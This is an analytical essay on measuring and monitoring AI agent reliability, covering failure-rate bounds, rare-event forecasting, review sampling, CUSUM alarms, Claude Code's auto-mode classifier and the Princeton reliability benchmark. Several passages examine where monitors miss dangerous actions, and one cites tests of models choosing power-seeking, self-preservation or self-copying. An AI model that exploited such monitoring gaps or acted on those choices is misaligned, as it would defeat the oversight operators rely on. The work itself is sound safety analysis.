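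AI agents are in some ways easier to test than aircraft, because operators can run many copies at once and a failure rate of one in a million is a far less demanding target than the aviation standard. But someone has to judge whether each action was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that in accelerated testing generally, judging an output often takes longer than producing it.

### Adding other evidence

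These calculations show that a clean record cannot establish much on its own, not that a system is unreliable. Operators usually know something else about an agent, and a Bayesian analysis can include it as a prior. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a prior is equivalent to a certain number of clean actions, which are added to the number observed. An operator who can check only 30,000 actions but wants the assurance that three million clean actions would give needs a prior equivalent to the other 2.97 million.

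Such a belief needs strong support, and a developer's past success offers little. If eight earlier models all met a reliability target, the same authors' formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one a 90% chance of meeting it. They are more sympathetic to arguments based on simple designs or small changes to trusted ones, but note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The same difficulty arises when an operator replaces one language model with another. A permission boundary can justify much stronger prior confidence that a particular failure won't happen. If an agent has no credentials for the production database, the operator has good reason to expect that the agent won't delete the database, even if nobody has checked any of its actions.

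Conservative Bayesian methods require an assessor to specify only part of their prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in ten million. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement, which puts the remaining 10% just above the limit the operator wants to rule out. If that limit is one in a million, about 830,000 clean actions raise confidence that the failure rate is within it to 95%. If the assessor is initially only 50% confident, the requirement rises to about 3.3 million, slightly more than the rule of three gives. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, so the operator must be able to justify that figure.

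Operators can also test agents on deliberately hard cases. If failures are 100 times as likely in the tests as in ordinary use, 30,000 clean tests give the same bound on the failure rate as three million clean actions in ordinary use. But that factor of 100 is hard to establish. An engineer can overload a bridge by a known amount, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that software often has no comparable measure of stress.

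*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt. It draws responses from a distribution in which failures are more common, then multiplies each failure by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original probability of response y and q(y) is its probability under the new distribution. If half of the sampled responses fail and each of those was a million times less likely originally, the estimated failure probability is one in two million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. Besides an estimate for one prompt, the operator also needs to know how often similar prompts will occur.

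Simulations of ordinary use address that question but still have the original problem of scale. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, but it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. The paper also notes that searches for a model's worst failures find examples without estimating how likely anyone is to encounter them.

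### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from tests that contain no failures by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will show a given behaviour in response to that query. An ordinary test runs each query once and records whether the model misbehaved, so a query that elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will usually look as safe as one that does so once in a billion. They can tell the two apart by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by using the model's output probabilities to calculate how likely it is to produce a specific harmful sentence.

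They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory supports this method. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three types. For the Gumbel type, the relationship between the score and the logarithm is approximately linear in the tail.

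The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore predict a serious risk at a scale that nobody has tested.

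To test their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made predictions from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would lead a developer to release a model with too little protection.

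The experiment closest to agents tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The 0.05 error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it has tools and a long task.

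The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can change them considerably. They also require test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution, which is no longer true if attackers adapt or users find new applications. The researchers checked the method only on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method gave false reassurance when they used it to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They used real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. According to their analysis, this can happen if the tail curves away from the straight line or if deployment contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. In the second case, the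 ten riskiest test queries give no information about the inputs that will cause the worst failures, so fitting a better curve would not help.

One experiment showed how a test can miss rare, dangerous inputs that appear in deployment. It used a small neural network that steers an agent through a grid, where about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts had an 87% chance of including none of these, whereas a deployment of 1,920 would contain about three. The proposed remedy was to train the agent so that forecasts of its risk from small tests became more accurate, while discouraging changes that would increase that risk. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold with the proposed training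 and 26-fold with the simpler training. The proposed training needs examples of the rare layouts, so it cannot prepare an agent for a danger its developers did not think to include.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports successful forecasts for unseen queries. It uses the formula 1 − P(risk ≤ level)ⁿ for the probability that at least one of n queries exceeds a chosen risk level. The deployment set was just over twice the size of the evaluation set, so this was a much easier test than extrapolating by a factor of 1,000.

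Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, when the queries are real and a change in use would show up in the data. For a chatbot, this means rerunning logged queries. For an agent halfway through a task, the operator would have to restore the files, accounts and earlier messages each time and prevent the repeated actions from taking effect.

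## Calculating what to check, what to sample and when to stop

An operator who cannot show that failures are rare can still compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that actions of one class fail with probability p, that a failure costs L on average, and that a check before execution catches a share c of the failures. The check is worthwhile for that class when

p × L × c > k + w + f × b

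where k is the cost of the review, w is the cost of making the agent wait, f is the false positive rate and b is the cost of blocking a harmless action.

Suppose an automated check costs half a cent per action, including the cost of delay, and catches 83% of failures. It also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and each false block causes 25 cents of extra work, so the total cost averages 0.6 cents per action. If one file read in 1,000 opens the wrong file and wastes five cents, checking a read saves about 0.004 cents on average, and the check costs about 145 times as much as it saves. If one database deletion in 10,000 is wrong and costs $500,000, the same check saves an average of $41.50 per deletion, nearly 7,000 times its cost.

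A file read can be the first step of a data leak. The harm happens when the agent sends the data out, so the operator can check outgoing emails instead of every read, as long as the reviewer can see what the agent has read.

The hardest number to find is p. For irreversible actions, the three million clean actions gave an upper bound of one in 8,000. If the operator uses that bound, the 0.6-cent check is worthwhile on any irreversible action whose failure would cost more than about $58. Some checks cost more. Dubey (2026) reports in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* that having a second model judge every step costs more than the agent itself.

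For a second check, c is the share of the failures missed by the first check that the second one catches. In the deletion example, the automated check leaves an expected loss of $8.50 per deletion. A person who catches half of the remaining failures saves $4.25, which is less than the cost of five minutes of most engineers' time. If one deletion in 1,000 were wrong, the same review would save $42.50. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even when they use an automated reviewer.

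The rule also treats a one in 10,000 chance of losing $500,000 the same as a certain loss of $50. An operator who would go bankrupt after the larger loss should check more than the rule requires, or remove the permission.

Factories face a similar choice with deliveries of parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the all-or-none rule of W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, which says that under certain conditions a company minimises its costs by inspecting either every item or none. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) calls the point where the better choice switches between the two Deming's tipping point. By the same reasoning, if an operator cannot tell an agent's actions in a class apart in advance and one of them is worth checking, then all of them are worth checking.

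It therefore helps to define classes narrowly. On the ten-point scale that Anthropic used to grade harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7, although both destroy data. An operator who puts them in one class will check too many scratch-file overwrites or too few database deletions.

### What a sample can find

Reviewing a random share of actions after execution is useful for estimating how often failures happen but poor at catching individual ones. If one of the fleet's million daily actions is dangerous, a reviewer who reads a random 1% has a 1% chance of seeing it. If this happens every day, the reviewer will take 100 days on average to find the first dangerous action. There must be at least about 300 dangerous actions for a 1% sample to have a 95% chance of including one.

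The same sample is quite good at measuring common failures. If the agents make 10,000 harmless slips in a day, a 1% sample contains about 100 of them, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

An operator is more likely to see consequential failures if reviewers sample irreversible actions more heavily. Suppose agents take one million actions a day, 8,000 of them irreversible, and reviewers can read 10,000. They read all the irreversible actions and a random 2,000 of the others, so each of the others has a one in 496 chance of selection. If eight irreversible actions fail and 1% of the others do, the reviewers find all eight irreversible failures and about 20 others. A uniform 1% sample would have only an 8% chance of including any of the eight.

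The raw failure rate in this sample is 28 in 10,000, or 0.28%, far below the true rate of 0.99%. To correct it, the operator counts each failure 1/π times, where π is the probability that the sample would include that action. The estimate is then 8 × 1 + 20 × 496 = 9,928 failures in a million actions. It is unbiased because an action with a one in 496 chance of selection counts 496 times when selected, and so once on average. But it is less precise than an estimate from a uniform sample of the same size, with a typical error of about 22% in the overall rate, compared with 10%. The correction works only if every class has some chance of selection. If reviewers never look at file reads, weighting cannot recover the failures among them.

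*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applied a similar idea to testing before deployment. The study used 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline-booking scenarios and gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for read-only requests to 5 for irreversible actions. Its method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial, it draws one value from every distribution, multiplies each value by that scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few trials have wide distributions, so the method still runs them sometimes.

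With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, compared with 25% when trials were spread evenly. A simpler rule, which usually picked the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, achieved most of this gain, reaching 82%. But failures were common in these data. The 50 trials scored 215 points on average and no failure scored more than five, so on average at least 43 of the 50 trials failed. When failures occur once in 10,000 runs, nearly every observed rate is zero, and the search has to rely almost entirely on the impact scores.

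Such a search also gives a misleading success rate. It chooses each trial based on earlier results, so the operator can correct the rate only if the system records the selection probabilities. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) found, on a coding benchmark, the same conflict between finding failures and estimating the success rate. Selecting the 20% of tasks that a model rated most likely to be difficult uncovered 53 of one agent's 136 failures, compared with 27 for a random selection, but it did not estimate the overall success rate well. An operator who wants to do both can reserve part of the review budget for a purely random sample.

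### Alarms that add up evidence

Reviewers and automatic checks label actions as successes or failures. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a monitoring team can use these labels as they arrive to decide between two failure rates, without fixing the number of actions in advance.

Suppose an operator has updated a model and wants to know whether the failure rate is still one in 1,000 or has doubled to two in 1,000. The operator keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.002/0.001), or about 0.69, because a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each success adds ln(0.998/0.999), or about −0.001. If the score reaches 6.9, the operator concludes that the rate has doubled, and if it reaches −6.9, that it hasn't. These limits keep the probability of each error to about 0.1%. On average, the test takes about 18,000 actions if the rate has doubled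 and 22,000 if it hasn't.

For continuous monitoring, the test has a drawback. After a month of normal operation at a million actions a day, a score without a lower limit would have fallen to about −9,200. If the failure rate then doubled, the score would need 24 days just to climb back to zero. The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

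new score = max(0, old score + value of the latest action)

An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold h. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) contrasts this with the earlier Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest measurement and can therefore be slow to detect small changes.

They also approximate the delay as the threshold divided by the average gain per observation after the change. If the rate doubles from one in 1,000, the average gain is 0.002 × 0.6931 − 0.998 × 0.0010015, or about 0.000387 per action. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.91, the delay is about 17,900 actions, which the fleet completes in 26 minutes. The approximation ignores the restarts at zero, which shorten the delay, and the amount by which the final failure overshoots the threshold, which lengthens it. The table gives results for other cases, with the chart tuned to the size of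 the increase.

| Normal failure rate | Increase | Actions before the alarm | Time for the fleet | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | twofold | 17,900 | 26 minutes | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | tenfold | 490 | 42 seconds | 5 |
| 1 in a million | twofold | 17.9 million | 18 days | 36 |
| 1 in a million | tenfold | 490,000 | 12 hours | 5 |

Detecting a doubling takes about 36 failures at either rate, because each failure adds the same amount of evidence. If each failure costs $1, the operator has lost about $36 by the time of the alarm. If each costs $500,000, the loss is about $18 million. System-level monitoring therefore detects changes quickly when failures are common and cheap, but slowly when they are rare and expensive. A more sophisticated chart would not help much. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a proof that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms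 has a shorter worst-case delay.

A better option is to monitor something more informative than rare failures. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a model starts to make things up, estimates that 33 measurements of each token (a word or part of one) supply about 3.5 units of evidence. Each action in the example above supplies 0.0004 units. For agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. These signals help only if they change when dangerous failures become more common. For example, an agent that confidently misreads an instruction may delete the wrong table without any step failing.

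### When the alarm's assumptions fail

A threshold of ln 1,000 guarantees only a short average time to a false alarm. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives that average as at least e^h observations, which at this threshold is 1,000 actions, or less than two minutes of the fleet's work. If failures are independent, the chart tuned to detect a doubling of the failure rate from one in 1,000 does much better, averaging about four million actions, or four days, between false alarms.

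Related failures make false alarms more frequent. Ten failures in quick succession add 6.93 to the score, which is enough to sound the alarm, so a single agent that misreads a folder name and sends 20 commands to the wrong place would trigger it without any change in the fleet. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a guarantee that does not require failures to be independent. Its alarm compares the whole record with a range of higher failure rates and sounds when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most α. The guarantee holds only if the probability of failure never exceeds the normal rate, whatever has just happened. The misread folder breaks this condition too, because once one command has gone to the wrong place, the next is more likely to do the same.

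If a chart is tuned to detect a doubling of the failure rate, its score tends to rise only when failures become at least 44% more common. After a smaller increase, the alarm sounds only if failures happen to cluster by chance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that analyses of charts tuned to the wrong change often assume that the score still rises after the actual change.

Agents' normal behaviour can also change for good reasons. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that each interaction depends on earlier ones and that prompts, users, tools and models change over time, so an operator should look for changes in behaviour after accounting for that history. In simulations by Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, monitoring with a fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning, while monitoring with an adaptive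 baseline missed an agent if it turned harmful slowly enough.

The delays in the table assume that somebody labels each failure immediately. If reviewers read only a random 1% of actions, the delays become 100 times as long, so detecting a doubling of the failure rate from one in 1,000 takes nearly two days, and from one in a million nearly five years. Labels may also arrive late. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system, found that some silent failures lasted weeks. In a sample of incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), detection took from half an hour to 120 days. The longest delay was for a system that kept retrieving outdated banking rules. A chart that could detect a change from 26 minutes of perfect labels would have made little difference there.

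### Rare dangers and false alarms

Checking every action avoids the gaps in a sample, but when dangerous actions are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, one in a million is dangerous, and an automated reviewer has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, the rates that Anthropic measured for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Each day, the reviewer blocks about 4,000 harmless actions and, on average, 0.83 dangerous ones, so only about one alarm in 4,800 is real. At two minutes per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take 17 people a full working day, and they would find a real danger about once every 29 hours.

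False alarms outnumber real ones because dangerous actions are rare, not because the classifier is unusually weak. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.83 in a million.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that reduces the burden of checking. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it with written reasoning. The filter alone has a false positive rate of 8.5% and a false negative rate of 6.6%. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about 11% of the actions the filter was right to flag. The slower reasoning runs on fewer than one in ten of the actions that reach the classifier.

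Checking only the 8,000 irreversible actions helps far more. If the dangerous action is always among them, this produces 32 false alarms, and the expected number of catches stays at 0.83.

| Check applied to the fleet's day | False alarms | Expected catches | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter, all actions | 85,000 | 0.93 | 91,000 |
| Both stages, all actions | 4,000 | 0.83 | 4,800 |
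| Both stages, irreversible actions only | 32 | 0.83 | 39 |

One person could review 32 alarms in about an hour. That calculation is optimistic, because irreversible actions probably look more suspicious than average and would cause more false alarms. A false positive rate of 5% would produce 400 alarms. Narrow targeting also depends on putting the dangerous actions in the right class. Anthropic lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, reasoning that reads and searches change nothing and that edits can be reviewed through version control. The classifier would therefore not check an edit that causes harm as soon as another program runs it.

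The other change is to reduce the work each false alarm causes. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so no person has to respond. If 4,000 false alarms a day are spread over 1,000 agents, each agent has only four retries a day. But the operator can't tell from a successful retry whether the original block was right, and so learns little about how often real dangers occur.

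Block counts alone are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing a block. In the fleet example, a CUSUM alarm based on all blocks would need about 220 years to detect a doubling of dangerous actions from one to two in a million, because false positives would obscure the change.

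### A test of sorting alarms by severity

Operators can also try to send people only the serious alarms. Boston, Hanson and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (June 2026). The paper is about detecting high-severity failures in production, but its data come from a simulated audit system. They created documents for 120 fictional manufacturing companies and ran the system on a clean set for each. For 100 of the companies, they ran it again with one planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible order of dates, making 220 runs in all.

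The audit system had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received none to compare. The researchers monitored the system with fixed rules and statistical tests that flagged unusual results. These were typically more than two standard deviations from the results for other documents in the same run or from those of other runs. The researchers then gave each finding a severity level adapted from a US military safety standard. People would investigate critical findings, while software would only track marginal ones.

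The monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 went to people, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of the 243 came from a simulator error. The simulator had counted hidden macOS files as documents, so one monitor reported missing documents in every run. The other 23 came from a test that compared how completely the system had extracted data in different runs.

The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues attribute this to the defects, which produced the same large number of findings whether or not the documents contained an error. They conclude that operators should start monitoring early and fix such defects first. They present their account of how these repairs would improve monitoring as a hypothesis.

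The severity levels deserve less confidence than the reduction suggests, because they depended only on which monitor had fired, and nobody measured how much harm the findings represented. The invoice defect stopped the system from doing its job, yet all 10,057 findings that pointed to it were rated marginal, which would have kept them from human reviewers. A fixed rule exposed the defect. Comparing runs is a poor way to find a fault that affects every run equally, because each run looks normal beside the others. Correlated failures across a fleet are hard to find by comparison for the same reason.

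### Exposure before anyone reacts

Even after a correct alarm, agents can do more harm until a person stops them. At a million actions a day, they take about 20,800 actions during a 30-minute delay, including about 167 irreversible ones. This delay comes on top of the time needed to detect the problem. If the failure rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the agents will have failed about 36 times when the alarm sounds and about 77 times when a person stops them half an hour later.

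Agents may also detect a problem without fixing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, found that this happened in about a third of the runs.

An operator can run the exposure calculation in reverse to set limits. If a fleet may make at most 50 wrong deletions before a person intervenes, and the person needs 30 minutes, the agents must not delete more than 100 records an hour. With the same response time, an acceptable spending loss of $5,000 gives a limit of $10,000 an hour. These hourly limits fail when nobody responds on time, since 100 deletions an hour add up to 800 over an unattended eight-hour night. Capping total deletions at 50 until a person raises the cap limits the loss however long the response takes.

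Such limits need to cover the fleet as well as each agent, since 1,000 agents that each delete one record stay within almost any individual limit. They stop legitimate work if set below normal peaks, and they can't prevent the first harmful action. A spending limit of $10,000 an hour still allows one wrong payment of $10,000, so the operator also needs a limit on each payment.

Delayed deletion keeps the first harmful action reversible for a while. When an agent deletes a record, the system hides it but keeps the data for, say, 30 days, so a person who notices a wrong deletion within that time can reverse it. The holding period should be longer than the longest the operator expects detection to take, and the sample in *Evaluation Blindness* includes incidents that took 60 and 120 days to detect. The agent must not have permission to erase the held copy. Storage costs and legal duties to erase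 personal data limit how long the operator can keep the data. Holding payments in the same way would delay legitimate ones.

When a model or prompt changes, a staged rollout reduces the number of actions exposed to a new fault. If 1% of the fleet receives the update first, a 30-minute delay exposes 208 actions instead of 20,800. A full day at this stage produces 10,000 actions, almost certainly enough to reveal a fault that affects one action in 1,000. A fault that affects one in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing that day. To guard against rare faults, the operator can also widen permissions in stages, letting the updated agents make irreversible changes only after they have done other work.

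Automatic stops act without waiting for a person, much as trading halts do on stock exchanges. Suppose the fleet normally has 100 failures a day, or about four an hour, and a rule halts it after 15 failures in one hour. If failures are independent, chance alone would trigger the rule about once every three and a half years. If a faulty update made every action fail, the rule would halt the fleet in little more than a second, although actions already under way might still finish. The rule is slow to detect smaller increases in the failure rate. If the rate doubled, the rule would take nearly two days on average to trigger, compared with about four hours for a CUSUM chart, so an operator has reason to use both.

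Operators can respond to an alarm without stopping everything. Xie lists switching to a fallback and suspending one feature among the possible responses. Dubey instead returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for trying again, and raised task success from 52% to 73%. The method works only if nothing irreversible happened after that step. A sudden halt can also do damage, for example by leaving a database half converted, so the operator has to decide in advance what state the agents should stop in.

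Claude Code halts a session after three consecutive blocked actions or 20 in total, then prompts the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present. If an agent kept attempting dangerous actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through before the third block. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that never attempted anything dangerous would still reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 checked actions.

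## Benchmark experiments that run the same tasks repeatedly

To set thresholds like these, an operator needs to know how often an agent fails and how much its results vary between attempts. A benchmark that runs each task once measures only how often the agent fails. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, it might solve the same 80 every time, so the operator could avoid giving it the other 20. Or it might have an 80% chance of solving each task, so any of them could go wrong. The operator can only tell which is true by running each task several times.

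### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions with short answers. Answering them may require browsing the web, running code or reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings or issues refunds, and succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. In some of these, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the answer key required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel.

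The experiments set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token. Repeated runs still differed, because small rounding errors vary with factors like how many other requests the server is handling. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

The researchers also ran the tasks under less favourable conditions. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, changed the names and formats in the tools' data, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. After each run, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules. The researchers used the results to score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from 0 to 1.

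Consistency includes whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it attempts a task:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. If it solves a task in four runs out of five, p̂ₜ is 0.8 and the task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five score 0.04, while five successes or five failures score 1. The first version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a score of zero because of a mistake in the variance calculation, so its consistency scores are too low. The Princeton group's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the mistake. The full consistency score also covers how similar the agent's actions are between runs and how much its costs and running time vary.

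Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that solves 75% of tasks normally and 60% when the instructions are paraphrased scores 0.8 for prompt robustness.

Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident incurs a penalty of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

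The safety score follows a classical formulation of risk that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The severity of a violation is 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. A violation can occur in a successful run, for example if the agent changes the right booking without verifying the caller's identity.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Engineers usually define reliability as a probability of success instead, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition requires a clear notion of failure and a known mix of tasks, and that neither exists yet for agents.

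### Better calibration, similar consistency

Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of runs and scored 0.69 overall, while the most accurate succeeded in 80.0% and scored 0.85. The researchers conclude that 24 months of progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, they found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

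The τ-bench results on the dashboard's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show which parts of the score changed.

| Model and release date | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Calibration | Runs with a violation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 of 26 | 0.33 | 50 of 78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 of 26 | 0.73 | 4 of 78 | 0.81 |
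| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 of 26 | 0.89 | 5 of 78 | 0.89 |

The dashboard gives only scores and percentages, but readers can calculate the number of successes if each model ran each task three times. The figures do not fit the five runs per task that the paper describes. For example, 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times each), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five times each) gives that percentage.

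Calibration measures whether an agent that says it is 80% confident succeeds about 80% of the time. It improved greatly, which raised the predictability score and accounts for most of the rise in the overall score. Violations fell from 64% of runs to about 6%. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is a single run, which could easily be chance. Consistency hardly changed. With only 26 tasks, five mixed results are not clearly better than seven.

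Outcome consistency is also easy to misread, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score. The least accurate of the 15 agents had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, while an agent that succeeded in about half of its runs had the lowest, at 0.55. The score partly depends on accuracy, since an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs cannot score below 0.36, while one that succeeds in half can score close to zero. This dependence weakens the claim that the measures are independent of capability. It also makes "small gains" hard to interpret, because a poor agent's overall score is already well above zero.

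### What the scores mean for monitoring

An operator could let an agent's confident actions through and send the rest to a person, but this works only if the agent is less confident when it is about to fail. The study measures this as discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failed one. Random ratings would score 0.5. The most accurate agent averaged 0.54 across the two benchmarks, and the best score was 0.75. A well-calibrated agent can still discriminate poorly. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence, its ratings are right on average but don't help a reviewer decide which runs to read.

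These ratings also came after the run had ended. A reviewer who had to approve a refund would need a rating before it went out, and the study did not test ratings given before an action.

Agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order and the amount of time, money and other resources they used. The study scores the consistency of resource use as e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across these resources. The median agent scored 0.74, so its resource use typically varied by about 30% of the mean when it repeated a task. Operators have to set alarms for unusual sequences of actions or rising costs loosely enough to allow for this normal variation, which delays the detection of real problems.

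Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness (coping with faulty tools), possibly because few faults reached them. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About one injected fault in ten would survive all three retries, so agents would have encountered a failed call only about 2% of the time. This could also explain some of the contrast with *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, in which agents mishandled tool faults in about half of the runs.

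Agents had more trouble with paraphrased instructions, scoring from 0.76 to 0.96. The effect was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does less damage on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while on GAIA it can send an agent searching the web in an entirely different direction. Good results with one wording of an instruction may therefore overstate how well an agent will do when users write their own.

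### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because the average would hide rare, severe failures. They recommend treating safety as a separate hard constraint. Suppose an agent averages 0.85 on the other three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its runs. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety as a fourth dimension would raise its overall score to 0.885.

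The safety score has a similar problem. A high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, but losses from real failures can differ by a factor of thousands or more. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's five violations on τ-bench had an average severity of 0.6, which is possible only if the judge rated one or two of them high. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation across all the models, and an airline would want to know how much money they involved. The judge was a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that this raises its own reliability concerns.

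The researchers argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, however capable the agent, unless it never fails. Two agents with the same success rate can pose very different problems. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the cause and its operator can restrict its use. Both are harder when the agent fails on different tasks each time.

Their reply is convincing for agents that succeed 80% of the time, but less so for consistency at very high success rates. An agent that succeeds in 99.99% of its runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.9996, so an operator would learn almost nothing new from the measure, though the severity of the agent's failures would still matter.

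### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

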